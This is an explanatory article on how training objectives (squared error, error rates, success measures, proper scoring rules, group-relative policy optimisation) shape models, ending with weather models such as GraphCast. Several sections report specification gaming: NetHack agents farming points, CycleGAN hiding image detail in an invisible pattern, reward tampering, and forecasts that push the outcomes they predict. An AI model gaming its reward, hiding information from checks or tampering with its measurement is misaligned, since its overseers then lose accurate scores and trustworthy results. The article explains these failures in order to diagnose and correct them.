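# Loss, error and success as training objectives, and how trained models game them

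## What a training objective is and what gaming it means

A training objective is a rule for scoring a machine-learning model during training. The training procedure repeatedly changes the model to improve its score. The rule may measure how far a forecast was from what happened, count wrong answers, or record whether a robot finished its task. It stands in for something the designers care about but find hard to score directly, such as useful forecasts or software that works.

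Training optimizes a model's score, which can rise without any improvement in what the score is meant to measure. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of learning systems that surprised the people who built them. In many of these, the system earned a high score in a way that was neither intended nor useful.

### How a model trains

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues) compares the parameters to knobs. Training starts with the knobs in random positions, takes some examples, turns the knobs so that the program does better on those examples, and repeats. Gradient descent is the usual method for deciding which way to turn them. At each step, it calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the average score on the training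 examples, then moves each parameter a little in the direction that improves the score.

A model can score well on its training examples by memorising them and still do badly on new ones, which practitioners call overfitting. As Zhang and colleagues put it, a student who memorises the practice questions may still fail the exam. Designers therefore hold back some of the data, called the test set, and check the finished model on it.

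A model's purpose is what its designers want from it. A criterion is any rule that turns the model's output or behaviour into a score, and its optimum is the output or behaviour that scores best. A training objective is a criterion that training pushes the model to improve. A metric is a criterion that people use afterwards to judge a model or choose between models. A model's training objective and metric are often different criteria, and neither need match its purpose.

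Criteria fall into three families:

- A prediction loss measures how far a prediction is from the outcome, so lower is better. For numbers the most common loss is squared error, the square of the difference.
- An error rate is the share of cases that a classifier gets wrong. A narrow miss and a wild one count the same.
- A success measure scores what an acting system brings about, such as a finished task or points in a game.

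Losses and error rates usually score a model's statements about a world it doesn't affect. A success measure scores the results of the model's actions, which can also affect whatever does the measuring.

### One forecast under five criteria

In an invented example, tomorrow has a 0.7 probability of no rain, a 0.2 probability of 10 mm and a 0.1 probability of 40 mm. Even if a forecaster knows these probabilities exactly, the best forecast depends on how it will be scored.

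| Criterion | Best answer | Its average score | A rival answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on the amount | 6 mm | 144 | 0 mm scores 180 |
| Absolute error on the amount | 0 mm | 6 | 6 mm scores 8.4 |
| Squared error on the chance of rain | 30% | 0.21 | 0% scores 0.30 |
| Error rate, "rain" or "dry" | "dry" | wrong 30% of the time | "rain" is wrong 70% of the time |
| Cost to the owner of a flood barrier | raise it | 1 | leaving it down costs 2 |

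The forecast that minimises squared error is the mean, 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 6 mm. Squaring penalises large misses so heavily that the 40 mm day pulls the forecast up to 6 mm, even though no day gets exactly 6 mm of rain. Absolute error penalises every millimetre equally, so the best forecast is the median, which is zero when seven days in ten are dry.

The last row assumes that raising the barrier costs 1 and that a 40 mm day with the barrier down costs 20. Leaving it down then costs 0.1 × 20 = 2 on average, so the owner should raise it even though the most likely weather is dry. Raising it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a 40 mm day exceeds 5%, but none of the forecasts in the other rows includes that chance. A certain 6 mm has the same mean as this forecast. A 30% chance of 10 mm, with no chance of 40 mm, has the same median, the same chance of rain and the same best guess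 of "dry". In both cases the barrier should stay down.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) treats forecasting and acting as the same problem of choosing the option with the lowest average loss, given the probabilities of the outcomes and the loss each option would incur. Gneiting also simulated what happens when the scoring criterion doesn't match the task. Over 100,000 days of a volatile asset price, he compared a statistician, who knew the process and forecast its true mean, with an optimist who always forecast 5 and a pessimist who always forecast 0.05. Under squared error, the statistician did best by a clear margin, scoring 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. Under absolute error, the pessimist did slightly better than the statistician, with 0.96 against 0.97. Under relative error, which divides the miss by the forecast, the optimist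 did best.

Gneiting then added a forecaster who had the statistician's knowledge and also knew the criterion in advance. This forecaster matched or beat the others on every criterion. Under absolute percentage error, which divides the size of the error by the actual price, the winning forecast was one ten-billionth, which is useless to an investor.

Probability forecasts need a further check, because a single day's weather can't show whether "30%" was right. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so it should rain on about 30% of the days when they say 30%. But in a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella today. Forecasters therefore use scores that also reward telling wet days from dry ones. They prefer proper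 scoring rules, under which they get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

### Why designers settle for a convenient criterion

Training the forecaster on flood costs instead of squared error would be difficult in practice. Training scores a very large number of examples many times over, so each score has to take little compute. The score also has to provide information often, but flood costs rarely would, because floods are rare. Finally, gradient descent needs a score that changes smoothly as the parameters change.

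Squared error changes smoothly. For a model whose only parameter is *x*, its forecast for tomorrow's rain in millimetres, the slope of the average squared error is 2(*x* − 6). If the forecast starts at 0 and each step moves it against the slope by a tenth of the slope's size, it goes to 1.2, then to 2.16, and closes in on 6. The error rate doesn't change smoothly. If a model answers "rain" whenever its probability of rain exceeds 50%, moving that probability from 30% to 31% changes no answer, so the error rate stays the same and can't be used to tell which direction is better. Zhang and colleagues note that in such cases designers commonly train on a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss.

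Success measures more often fail because success is too rare. Dharna and colleagues give the example of NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. To win, a player must reach the bottom of the dungeon, take an amulet and carry it back to the surface. A computer can easily detect a win, but wins are so rare that a program rewarded only for winning has nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore commonly train on the game's running score, which rises as the player kills monsters, collects gold and descends. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring programs stayed on the early levels and kept killing monsters there instead of heading for the amulet. The running score was a poor proxy, meaning a criterion that stands in for the purpose.

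### Reinforcement learning

The NetHack programs that train on game score use reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to it. The system's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a cycle in which the policy picks an action, the environment responds with a new observation, and a reward function assigns a number to the step. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total of these numbers. The system has to learn which actions are rewarded by trying them, because nobody gives it the right action in the way that a rain gauge gives a forecaster the right answer.

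Most versions give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward that arrives after *k* steps by γ^*k*, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the quicker route scores slightly better. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. We can also interpret 1 − γ as the chance that everything ends at the next step, so γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of about 20 steps. The discount factor is part of the criterion because it determines whether a large later reward can outweigh small earlier ones.

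For language models, the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) names group relative policy optimization as a representative method. The company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model to solve mathematical problems. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a scorer gives each answer *i* a reward *r*ᵢ. The method then computes an advantage for each answer:

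*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose the model writes eight answers, two of them right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that only how an answer compares with the other answers to the same prompt matters. An older method, PPO, trained a second network to help estimate the advantage, and the group comparison removes the need for one, according to *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). In the version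 that paper describes, the rewards come from a verifier, which is a program or model that checks outputs.

*RePO* (2025) points out that comparing answers within a group fails when they all earn the same reward, because every advantage is then zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens when questions are far too easy or far too hard.

DeepSeek's researchers sampled 64 answers to each question, from a pool of about 144,000 questions, and penalised the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. Reinforcement learning made the model's most frequent answer right more often, but it did not raise the chance that at least one answer in a batch was right. The researchers concluded that training had mostly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. The method reinforces tricks in the same way as sound solutions, so if one answer in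 a group of 64 fools the scorer, training makes that answer more likely. In the basic version, every word of an answer also receives the same advantage, so training reinforces a correct final number equally whether the reasoning before it was good or bad.

### Gaming and where it comes from

Gaming means raising the score in a way that does not serve the purpose. The word does not imply intent, and the NetHack programs had no information about what their designers would have preferred. Reward hacking is gaming by a system that designers train or guide with rewards. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title phrase for much the same thing and attributes the problem to how people specify the task, including their choice of training environment and reward. A better learning algorithm does not fix the problem. According to the paper, a strong algorithm may find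 an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss, leaving the weaker one closer to the intended behaviour.

Gaming also happens without any reward. Dharna and colleagues retell the case of CycleGAN, an image model that researchers trained to turn aerial photographs into maps and the maps back into photographs. Its loss was low only if the final photograph matched the original. A plain map holds too little detail to recreate the photograph, so the model learned to hide the detail in the map as a faint pattern that people could not see. Black dots on a white roof reappeared in the final photograph, although that part of the map looked solid grey.

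The general observation is called Goodhart's law, commonly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, in a passage that *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes, that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. Later writers have formalized the idea.

Poor results under a criterion can have different causes, which need different repairs. Sometimes the optimum itself is wrong, as it is for the barrier owner who receives a forecast of 6 mm. More data or better training would only produce that forecast more reliably, so the designers have to change the criterion.

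In other cases the objective has the right optimum, but training does not reach it. Dive into Deep Learning's *Optimization and Deep Learning* describes how gradient descent can stall in a dip that is not the lowest one, or where the slope is nearly zero and each step hardly moves the parameters. Too little data has a similar effect. If the chance of rain tomorrow is 30%, that is the best forecast under a proper score, but a model that has seen only one month of records with two wet days will lean towards 7%. In NetHack, a reward for winning alone has the right optimum but gives the model no practical way to reach it. The designers instead used the running score, which makes learning possible but has a different optimum.

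The measurement can also fail, so that the recorded score no longer reflects what happened. If a tree shelters the rain gauge, a forecaster trained on its readings learns to predict the readings rather than the rainfall. A system that acts can cause the error itself. If it controls the flood barrier and its reward comes from a water sensor, it could score perfectly by keeping only the sensor dry. Krakovna and colleagues discuss an extreme form, reward tampering, in which a system changes the reward where it is stored, on a computer or in a person's preferences. Accidental measurement errors matter too. *DeepSeekMath* notes that current training methods rely fully on the reward signal, even though about 20% of the labels are wrong in one carefully annotated dataset of reasoning steps.

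To tell these causes apart, we can ask whether the outcome would still be unwelcome if training and measurement were flawless. If it would, the optimum is wrong. Some cases are still hard to classify. CycleGAN's hidden pattern is a wrong optimum if the loss required only a matching photograph, but a fooled measurement if the loss was meant to check that the map had captured the scene. Dharna and colleagues have the same difficulty separating flawed rewards from loosely built environments, since the reward and the environment together define the task.

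## Probability forecasts scored by log loss or squared error

Many scores for probability forecasts look sensible but let forecasters improve their average score by stating probabilities they don't believe. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed a score that prevents this in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), and the statistician I. J. Good proposed another in *Rational Decisions* (1952). In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021), Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues trace the study of such scores to these two papers and describe two aims, to encourage truthful forecasts and to compare the accuracy of different forecasters. Engineers now train models on both scores.

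### What makes a score proper

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is *q* and reports *p*. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than *p* = *q*, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

The most natural score can reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. It gives them points equal to the probability they assigned to what happened, so a forecast probability *p* of rain earns *p* on a wet day and 1 − *p* on a dry one. If the forecaster believes the chance of rain is *q* = 0.7, their expected score is 0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.4*p*. This is highest at *p* = 1, so they maximize their expected score by forecasting certain rain.

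Suppose the chance of rain is 0.7 and a model forecasts it as *p*. The Brier score is the squared difference between *p* and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. Its expected value is 0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*², which simplifies to 0.21 + (*p* − 0.7)² and is lowest at *p* = 0.7. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. Its expected value, −0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*), is also lowest at *p* = 0.7, the only point where its slope, −0.7/*p* + 0.3/(1 − *p*), is zero.

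| Report when the true chance is 70% | Linear score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Log loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.30 | infinite |

There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, because any strictly convex function *G* on the range from 0 to 1 yields one. The graph of *G* is a curve that bends upwards, and each reported probability *p* corresponds to the straight line that touches the curve at *p*. The forecaster's score is the height of that line at 1 if the event happens and its height at 0 if it doesn't. If the event has probability *q*, the expected score is the line's height at *q*. The line lies below the curve everywhere except where it touches, so the forecaster maximises the expected score by reporting *q*. The curve *G*(*p*) = −*p*(1 −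 *p*) gives the Brier score and *G*(*p*) = *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) gives log loss, both with the sign reversed.

The two rules differ most on confident forecasts that turn out wrong. If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, the Brier score is 0.81 and the log loss is 2.3. If the forecaster had said 0.1%, the Brier score would be 0.998 and the log loss 6.9. The Brier score can't exceed 1, so making a badly wrong forecast more extreme adds little to the penalty. Log loss has no upper limit, and a single event that happens after a forecast of 0% makes the average infinite.

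*Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2026) builds on the result that the cost of acting on a forecast is itself a proper scoring rule. The flood-barrier owner in the earlier example raises the barrier when the chance of a 40 mm day exceeds 5%. A forecaster who has to pay the owner's costs can't do better than report the true chance. The rule isn't strictly proper, though, because the owner raises the barrier whether the forecaster reports 6% or 60%, and the cost is the same.

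Many such owners could each have a different threshold *t*. An owner who raises the barrier whenever the forecast exceeds *t* wastes *t* on a false alarm and loses an avoidable 1 − *t* in a missed flood. Adding up these costs with equal weight on every threshold gives half the Brier score. Other proper rules weight the thresholds differently, so the choice of rule determines whose decisions count most in the score. Log loss weights each threshold by 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), which puts about 25 times as much weight on a threshold of 1% as on one of 50%.

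### Five proper rules, one model

In theory, the choice of scoring rule shouldn't affect the forecasts, since all strictly proper rules have the same optimum. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested this in practice in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, to forecast real events, varying only the rule that produced the reward.

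Each question asked whether an event would happen by a given date 7 to 90 days ahead, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a formal ceasefire before March 2026. The model received summaries of news articles published before a cutoff date, wrote out its reasoning, then gave a probability. A separate system determined the outcome from later news. The researchers trained the model on 7,076 questions and tested it on another 965, of which 28.5% resolved to yes. Training compared the model's answers to each question in groups of eight.

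Besides log loss and the Brier score, the researchers used three less familiar rules. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²). The two beta rules follow the many-owners construction with other weights. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on low thresholds, with a peak at 12.5%, and Beta(8,8) concentrates it around 50%. To measure calibration error, they sorted the forecasts into ten bins, compared the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that happened, and averaged the gaps.

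| Reward during training | Brier score | Log loss | Calibration error | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.5132 | 0.0434 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.5185 | 0.0568 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.5273 | 0.0538 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.5223 | 0.0449 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.0954 | 2,692 |
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.1099 | 663 |

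Lower is better in the first three columns, and tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. For comparison, answering 28.5% to every question would give a Brier score of 0.204. Every trained model did better than the untrained one, and the models trained on the Brier score and on log loss each scored best on the measure they were trained on. The model trained on Beta(8,8) wrote by far the longest answers and made the worst forecasts of the five.

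The differences between the scoring rules are much less certain than the gain from training. The log-trained and Brier-trained models differ by only 0.0005 in Brier score, whereas the 95% interval for the Brier-trained model's gain over the untrained one runs from 0.012 to 0.031. The ranking also depends on the number of answers used per question. The table pools five, but with only one, the Beta(2,8) model has the best Brier score, 0.1653.

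The main comparison used one training run per rule, so chance differences between runs could account for some of the gaps. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier conditions with three random seeds each, and the pattern did not hold. The log-trained models had an average Brier score of 0.1651, slightly better than the 0.1662 of the models trained on the Brier score. They also still had better log loss and, on average, better calibration.

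The two training objectives still led to different kinds of error. The researchers split each model's performance into bias, a general tendency to forecast too high or too low; information, how much forecasts move with the outcomes; and noise, variation unrelated to the outcomes. Across the three seeds, Brier training produced more information, while log training produced less bias and noise. This could matter to users because averaging several answers removes noise but can't add information. In the main comparison, taking the median of five answers lowered the Brier-trained model's Brier score by 0.0038 and the log-trained model's by 0.0026.

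The evidence comes from one model, one dataset and one set of training settings that the researchers did not tune for each rule. Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs. The company's proprietary software generated the questions, so the experiment is harder for outsiders to repeat.

### Why a shared optimum taught different forecasters

The propriety of a scoring rule determines which forecast has the best expected score, but not which mistakes training will correct first or which will remain when training stops. Suppose a model writes forecasts of 2%, 10%, 30% and 60% for an event that then happens. Subtracting the group's average reward from each forecast's reward gives the advantages that drive the update.

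| Forecast | Advantage under the Brier score | Advantage under log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.36 | −1.93 |
| 10% | −0.20 | −0.32 |
| 30% | +0.12 | +0.78 |
| 60% | +0.45 | +1.47 |

Both rules make the model more likely to answer 60%. But log loss pushes it away from 2% six times as hard as from 10%, while the Brier score pushes less than twice as hard. Training on log loss therefore pushes hardest against extreme misses, which may be why it left less noise. Beta(8,8), by contrast, hardly distinguishes a forecast of 5% from one of 15%, and many forecasts belong in that range when most events in the dataset don't happen. So its poor calibration is unsurprising, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

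These differences would vanish with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent every probability exactly, but real models don't meet these conditions. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, found a similar pattern in models that predict a numerical column of a table from the other columns. They fine-tuned two such models under several proper rules, including some for continuous quantities, such as the continuous ranked probability score. Changing the training rule changed performance across the evaluation scores, and training on a rule did not reliably give the best result on that rule. They suggest treating the training rule as a setting to tune and choosing the evaluation rule to fit the decision at hand.

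The choice of scoring rule can determine which forecaster looks better. Witkowski and colleagues compare reports of 90% and 51% when the true chance is 70%. The 51% report has the better expected Brier score because it is slightly closer to 70%. The 90% report has the better expected spherical score, 0.73 against 0.71. Both rules are strictly proper, so a report of exactly 70% would have the best expected score under either.

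A standard proper rule also takes most of its training signal from common situations, regardless of the stakes. Raeth and Ludwig give the example of a wind farm that has to commit to its output hours ahead. In very high winds the turbines shut down, output drops from its peak to zero, and the operator pays a large penalty for the shortfall. Such hours are rare, so they have little effect on the average score.

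Raeth and Ludwig add the operator's cost to the training loss. In an artificial test where the costly outcome had a true probability of 40%, a model trained on the ordinary score gave it too little probability, and adding the cost moved the forecasts closer to 40%. Training on the cost alone produced good decisions but distorted the rest of the forecast, since many forecasts lead to the same action. When the two losses are combined, the true distribution remains the only optimum, but whoever trains the model has to know the costs in advance.

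### How the optimiser can spoil a proper rule

A small change to a proper rule can move its optimum. Because log loss can become infinite, programmers often cap it. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *ALPHABET* that one common cap makes the rule improper. If the program treats any probability below 0.1% as 0.1% when it scores the actual outcome, a forecaster who believes the chance of an event is 0.05% gains a tiny amount on average by reporting 0%. That report gets a perfect score when the event doesn't happen, and the cap limits the penalty when it does. Turtel and colleagues instead restricted reports to between 0.1% and 99.9% before scoring, so reports of 0% and 0.05% get the same score and the forecaster gains nothing by misreporting.

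Dividing by the standard deviation in group relative policy optimization causes a much larger distortion. Suppose the true chance of an event is 80%, and half of a model's answers say 80% and half say 90%. Under log loss, before the division, the 90% answers beat the group's average by 0.059 when the event happens and fall short of it by 0.347 when it doesn't. On average they lose 0.8 × 0.059 − 0.2 × 0.347 = −0.022, so training favours the honest answer, as it should.

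After division by the standard deviation, the 90% answers score +1 whenever the event happens and −1 whenever it doesn't. Their average becomes 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, so training strongly favours the exaggerated forecast. The division removes the size of the penalty for a confident miss, which had given honest forecasts the better average score. The same would happen with answers of 90% and 99%, so the forecasts keep moving towards certainty.

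Ye and colleagues derive the distorted optimum for any number of outcomes. Let *q*ₖ be the true probability of outcome *k*, and σₖ the spread of the scores across the model's answers when *k* happens. Ignoring a small constant that prevents division by zero, the update in a large group pushes the forecast towards probabilities proportional to *q*ₖ/σₖ. In the example, the target moves from 80% to 96%. As the answers become more extreme, the spreads become more unequal and the target moves again. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes, rather than make it overconfident.

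Experiments so far have found this result. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) first used artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own hidden rate of yes answers. With the division, a small model ended up answering 1%, the lowest available answer, in every category with a rate below one half, and 99%, the highest, in every category with a rate above one half. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division.

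They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether altering a given gene would strongly affect a cell, using outcomes from real CRISPR gene-editing experiments. Calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls, so it hardly changed (67% with the division and 68% without it) and would not have revealed the problem.

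The *ALPHABET* paper repeats the comparison in a more realistic setting. AlphaBet is a version of the language model GLM-4.5-Air that searches a news archive, reads articles and gives probabilities for events from the prediction market Polymarket. The researchers trained it with and without the division, under both the Brier score and log loss. Their form of the Brier score sums the squared errors over all possible outcomes and runs from 0 to 2, so the numbers aren't comparable with those above. The untrained model scored 0.731.

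| Reward | With division | Without division | Unusable answers, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 and 3 of 3,188 |
| Log loss | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 and 13 of 3,188 |

Training with the division left the overall score worse than no training. Unusable answers received the worst possible score in the last column, and they account for roughly half of the gap between the two versions under the Brier reward. Under log loss, both versions produced about equally few unusable answers, so nearly all of the gap comes from the probabilities. When Ye and colleagues compared only forecasts that were valid in both versions, the division still did significant harm under both rewards, although accuracy did not differ significantly.

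The fix is to leave out the division, as Turtel and colleagues did. Subtracting the group's average is harmless because it shifts all the rewards in a group equally. The fully trained AlphaBet, without the division, reached 0.626. To find the source of the gain, its researchers gave different models the same collected articles. AlphaBet's articles improved every model's score by 0.011 to 0.016, while its way of turning the same articles into probabilities improved scores by about 0.06. A proper score can thus reward both better research and better reporting of probabilities, though here most of the improvement came from the reporting.

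### Prizes for the best forecaster

Proper scoring rules encourage honesty in forecasters who want a good score, but many forecasters want to score better than others. For example, the machine-learning site Kaggle ranks submitted models on a leaderboard, and the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, gave its top 2% the title of superforecaster.

Witkowski and colleagues show how ranking forecasters by score can reward a false report. Suppose two forecasters put the chance of an event at 80% and 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Ranking discards the size of the difference between scores, as dividing by the spread does in the two-answer example above.

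Andrew Landgraf won Kaggle's 2017 contest to predict college basketball results with an entry that was not his best estimate of who would win. He described modelling the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searching for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

A contest that picks its winner without randomness cannot make honest reporting strictly best. There are finitely many possible winners but infinitely many possible reports, so some misreports must do as well as the truth. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a lottery. With *n* forecasters, each starts with a 1/*n* chance of the prize, which then changes by 1/*n* times the difference between their own score and the average score of the others. The score must be proper and lie between 0 and 1, with higher values better. Forecasters cannot affect each other's scores, so each has the best chance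 of winning by reporting honestly.

However, the incentive to report honestly is weak. In the two-forecaster example, using one minus the Brier score, the first forecaster estimates her chance of winning the prize at 50.5% if she is honest and 49.4% if she reports 95%. The lottery is also poor at picking out the best forecaster when there are many entrants, because nobody's chance can exceed 2/*n*. A second version holds a lottery for each event and awards the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the probability that this version picks the most accurate forecaster approaches 1 as the number of events grows. Neither version can use log loss, because log loss has no upper limit.

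### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The proofs that log loss and squared error are proper assume that the forecast doesn't affect the true probability. That is reasonable for rain, but a public forecast about a bank, an election or a share price can change what people do. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such forecasts performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020).

Suppose a rating agency publishes the chance that a bank will fail, and worried customers withdraw their money. If the agency says 0%, the chance of failure is 10%. Each percentage point it adds to the forecast adds 0.8 points to the true chance, so a forecast of 100% raises it to 90%. Only a forecast of 50% is accurate once published, but its expected Brier score of 0.25 is the worst of any forecast, because a 50% chance leaves the outcome as uncertain as possible. Forecasts of 0% and 100% are both wrong by ten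 percentage points, yet each has an expected score of 0.10. Log loss rules out those two forecasts, but its best expected scores still come from inaccurate forecasts of about 4% and 96%, which make the true chances about 13% and 87%.

An agency that maximised its score would therefore push the bank towards whichever result it could predict confidently. It would score the same whether its forecast saved the bank or ruined it. A training process that tries different forecasts and reinforces the ones that score well could lead to either result, even if no one intended it.

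One proposed remedy is to aim for a forecast that remains accurate after people react to it. Perdomo and colleagues study models that are repeatedly retrained on the outcomes their own predictions produced. If the outcomes don't respond too strongly to the predictions, and the loss is well behaved, the predictions settle. In the bank example, an agency that forecasts a 0% chance of failure sees a failure rate of 10%. It publishes 10% and sees 18%, then publishes 18% and sees about 24%, and eventually reaches 50%. That forecast is accurate, but the bank is now far more likely to fail than it was at the start, so a forecast can be accurate and still be bad for the people it affects.

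Another approach is to redesign the score. *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when a forecast can influence the outcome, the report that maximises an ordinary proper score generally doesn't match the forecaster's beliefs. For events with two outcomes and a known limit on that influence, the paper constructs scoring rules under which the highest-scoring report is as close as desired to an accurate one. It also proves that no such rules exist for more than two outcomes.

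The simplest way to keep a model from learning to influence the outcomes it forecasts is to train it on forecasts that nobody can act on. Turtel and colleagues scored their models on events that had already resolved, so no forecast could affect the outcome. A company loses this protection if it publishes a model's forecasts, lets clients act on them and then trains the next version on the results.

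## Weather models trained on mean squared error

In the earlier example, the forecaster who minimised squared error answered 6 mm, an amount of rain that no day would bring. The first global machine-learned weather models made the same kind of forecast over whole maps. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in 2023, models such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather matched or beat the leading physics-based system on standard scores. But the maps these models produced were too smooth, and the storms on them were too weak.

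### Why the first models used squared error

A conventional forecast solves equations for the motion of the atmosphere. GraphCast instead learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of the weather since 1979 that combines observations with a physics-based model. It takes two successive states of the atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later. The prediction covers wind, temperature, humidity and other quantities at every point of a global grid, about 86 million numbers. To forecast further ahead, GraphCast uses its own output as the next input.

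The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs the leading physics-based system, built a similar model called AIFS. GraphCast and the first AIFS were both trained to minimise mean squared error, which has none of the drawbacks that made flood costs impractical as a training objective. Squared error also needs only one forecast and one outcome, and the historical record contains only one outcome for each starting state. The square root of mean squared error was already a standard measure for comparing forecasts.

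### The double penalty

Suppose a storm will bring winds of 20 m/s to one of five neighbouring grid cells, each equally likely, and leave the other four calm. The table gives the expected error, summed over the five cells.

| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s in one cell, 0 in the rest | 640 | 32 |
| 0 in every cell | 400 | 20 |
| 4 m/s in every cell | 320 | 32 |

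A forecast that puts the storm in the wrong cell adds 400 to the squared error for the storm it missed and another 400 for the storm it wrongly predicted. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. A forecaster who correctly expects a storm but misplaces it therefore scores worse than one who forecasts no storm. The best forecast under squared error spreads a wind of 4 m/s across the possible cells, which is too weak to warn anyone of a storm.

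Subich and colleagues work out how much smoothing squared error rewards. Let *Y* be the true value of some quantity, measured as a departure from its average and scaled so that its standard deviation is 1. Let the forecast *X* have standard deviation *s* and correlation ρ with the truth. Then

expected squared error = E(*X*²) + E(*Y*²) − 2E(*XY*) = *s*² + 1 − 2*s*ρ

This equals (*s* − ρ)² + 1 − ρ², so it is lowest when *s* = ρ. Unless the forecast is perfect, ρ is below 1, so the best-scoring forecast varies less than the weather does.

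With ρ = 0.5, the error is lowest at *s* = 0.5, where it is 0.75. A forecast with the same correlation and realistic swings (*s* = 1) has an error of 1.0, the same as a forecast of the long-term average every day (*s* = 0). At this moderate level of skill, a model therefore beats the long-term average only if its swings are smaller than the real ones, and its error is lowest when they are half the size. Making the swings realistic barely raises the error when the weather is easy to predict, from 0.19 to 0.20 at ρ = 0.9, but at ρ = 0.2 it raises the error from 0.96 to 1.6.

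The same result holds separately for features of different sizes. Any weather map is a sum of waves, some thousands of kilometres long and some barely longer than the grid spacing, and the total squared error is the sum of the squared errors at each wavelength. The correlation between forecast and truth at one wavelength is called the coherence. It is generally lower for short waves, which are harder to predict than long ones, especially several days ahead, so a model that minimises squared error removes mostly fine detail.

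Subich and colleagues saw this while training a coarse version of GraphCast. For temperature waves about 400 km long, they compared the coherence with the amplitude ratio, which is the size of the forecast waves divided by the size of the real ones. After a brief adjustment from random outputs, the two stayed close, as the formula predicts. The model first flattened these waves, then partly restored them as it learned to predict them. When training moved on to forecasts of up to three days, the waves grew weaker with each extra step.

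The full-resolution GraphCast has grid points a quarter of a degree apart, roughly 30 km, but in its five-day forecasts, waves shorter than about 1,250 km had lost at least a quarter of their energy. Its forecast of winter storm Eunice, made three and a half days before the storm crossed north-west Europe in February 2022, was too weak and too smooth. GraphCast predicts hurricane tracks well because winds thousands of kilometres across steer the hurricanes. Hurricanes themselves are much smaller, and the model underpredicted their strength.

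Training worked as intended here and taught the model to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, but that average is the wrong forecast for anyone who needs to know how strong a storm might be. Blurring also makes models harder to compare, because a model can lower its squared error by blurring its maps without adding any information about the weather. GraphCast's developers ran extensive comparisons that allowed for blurring, to show that it did not account for their model's lead.

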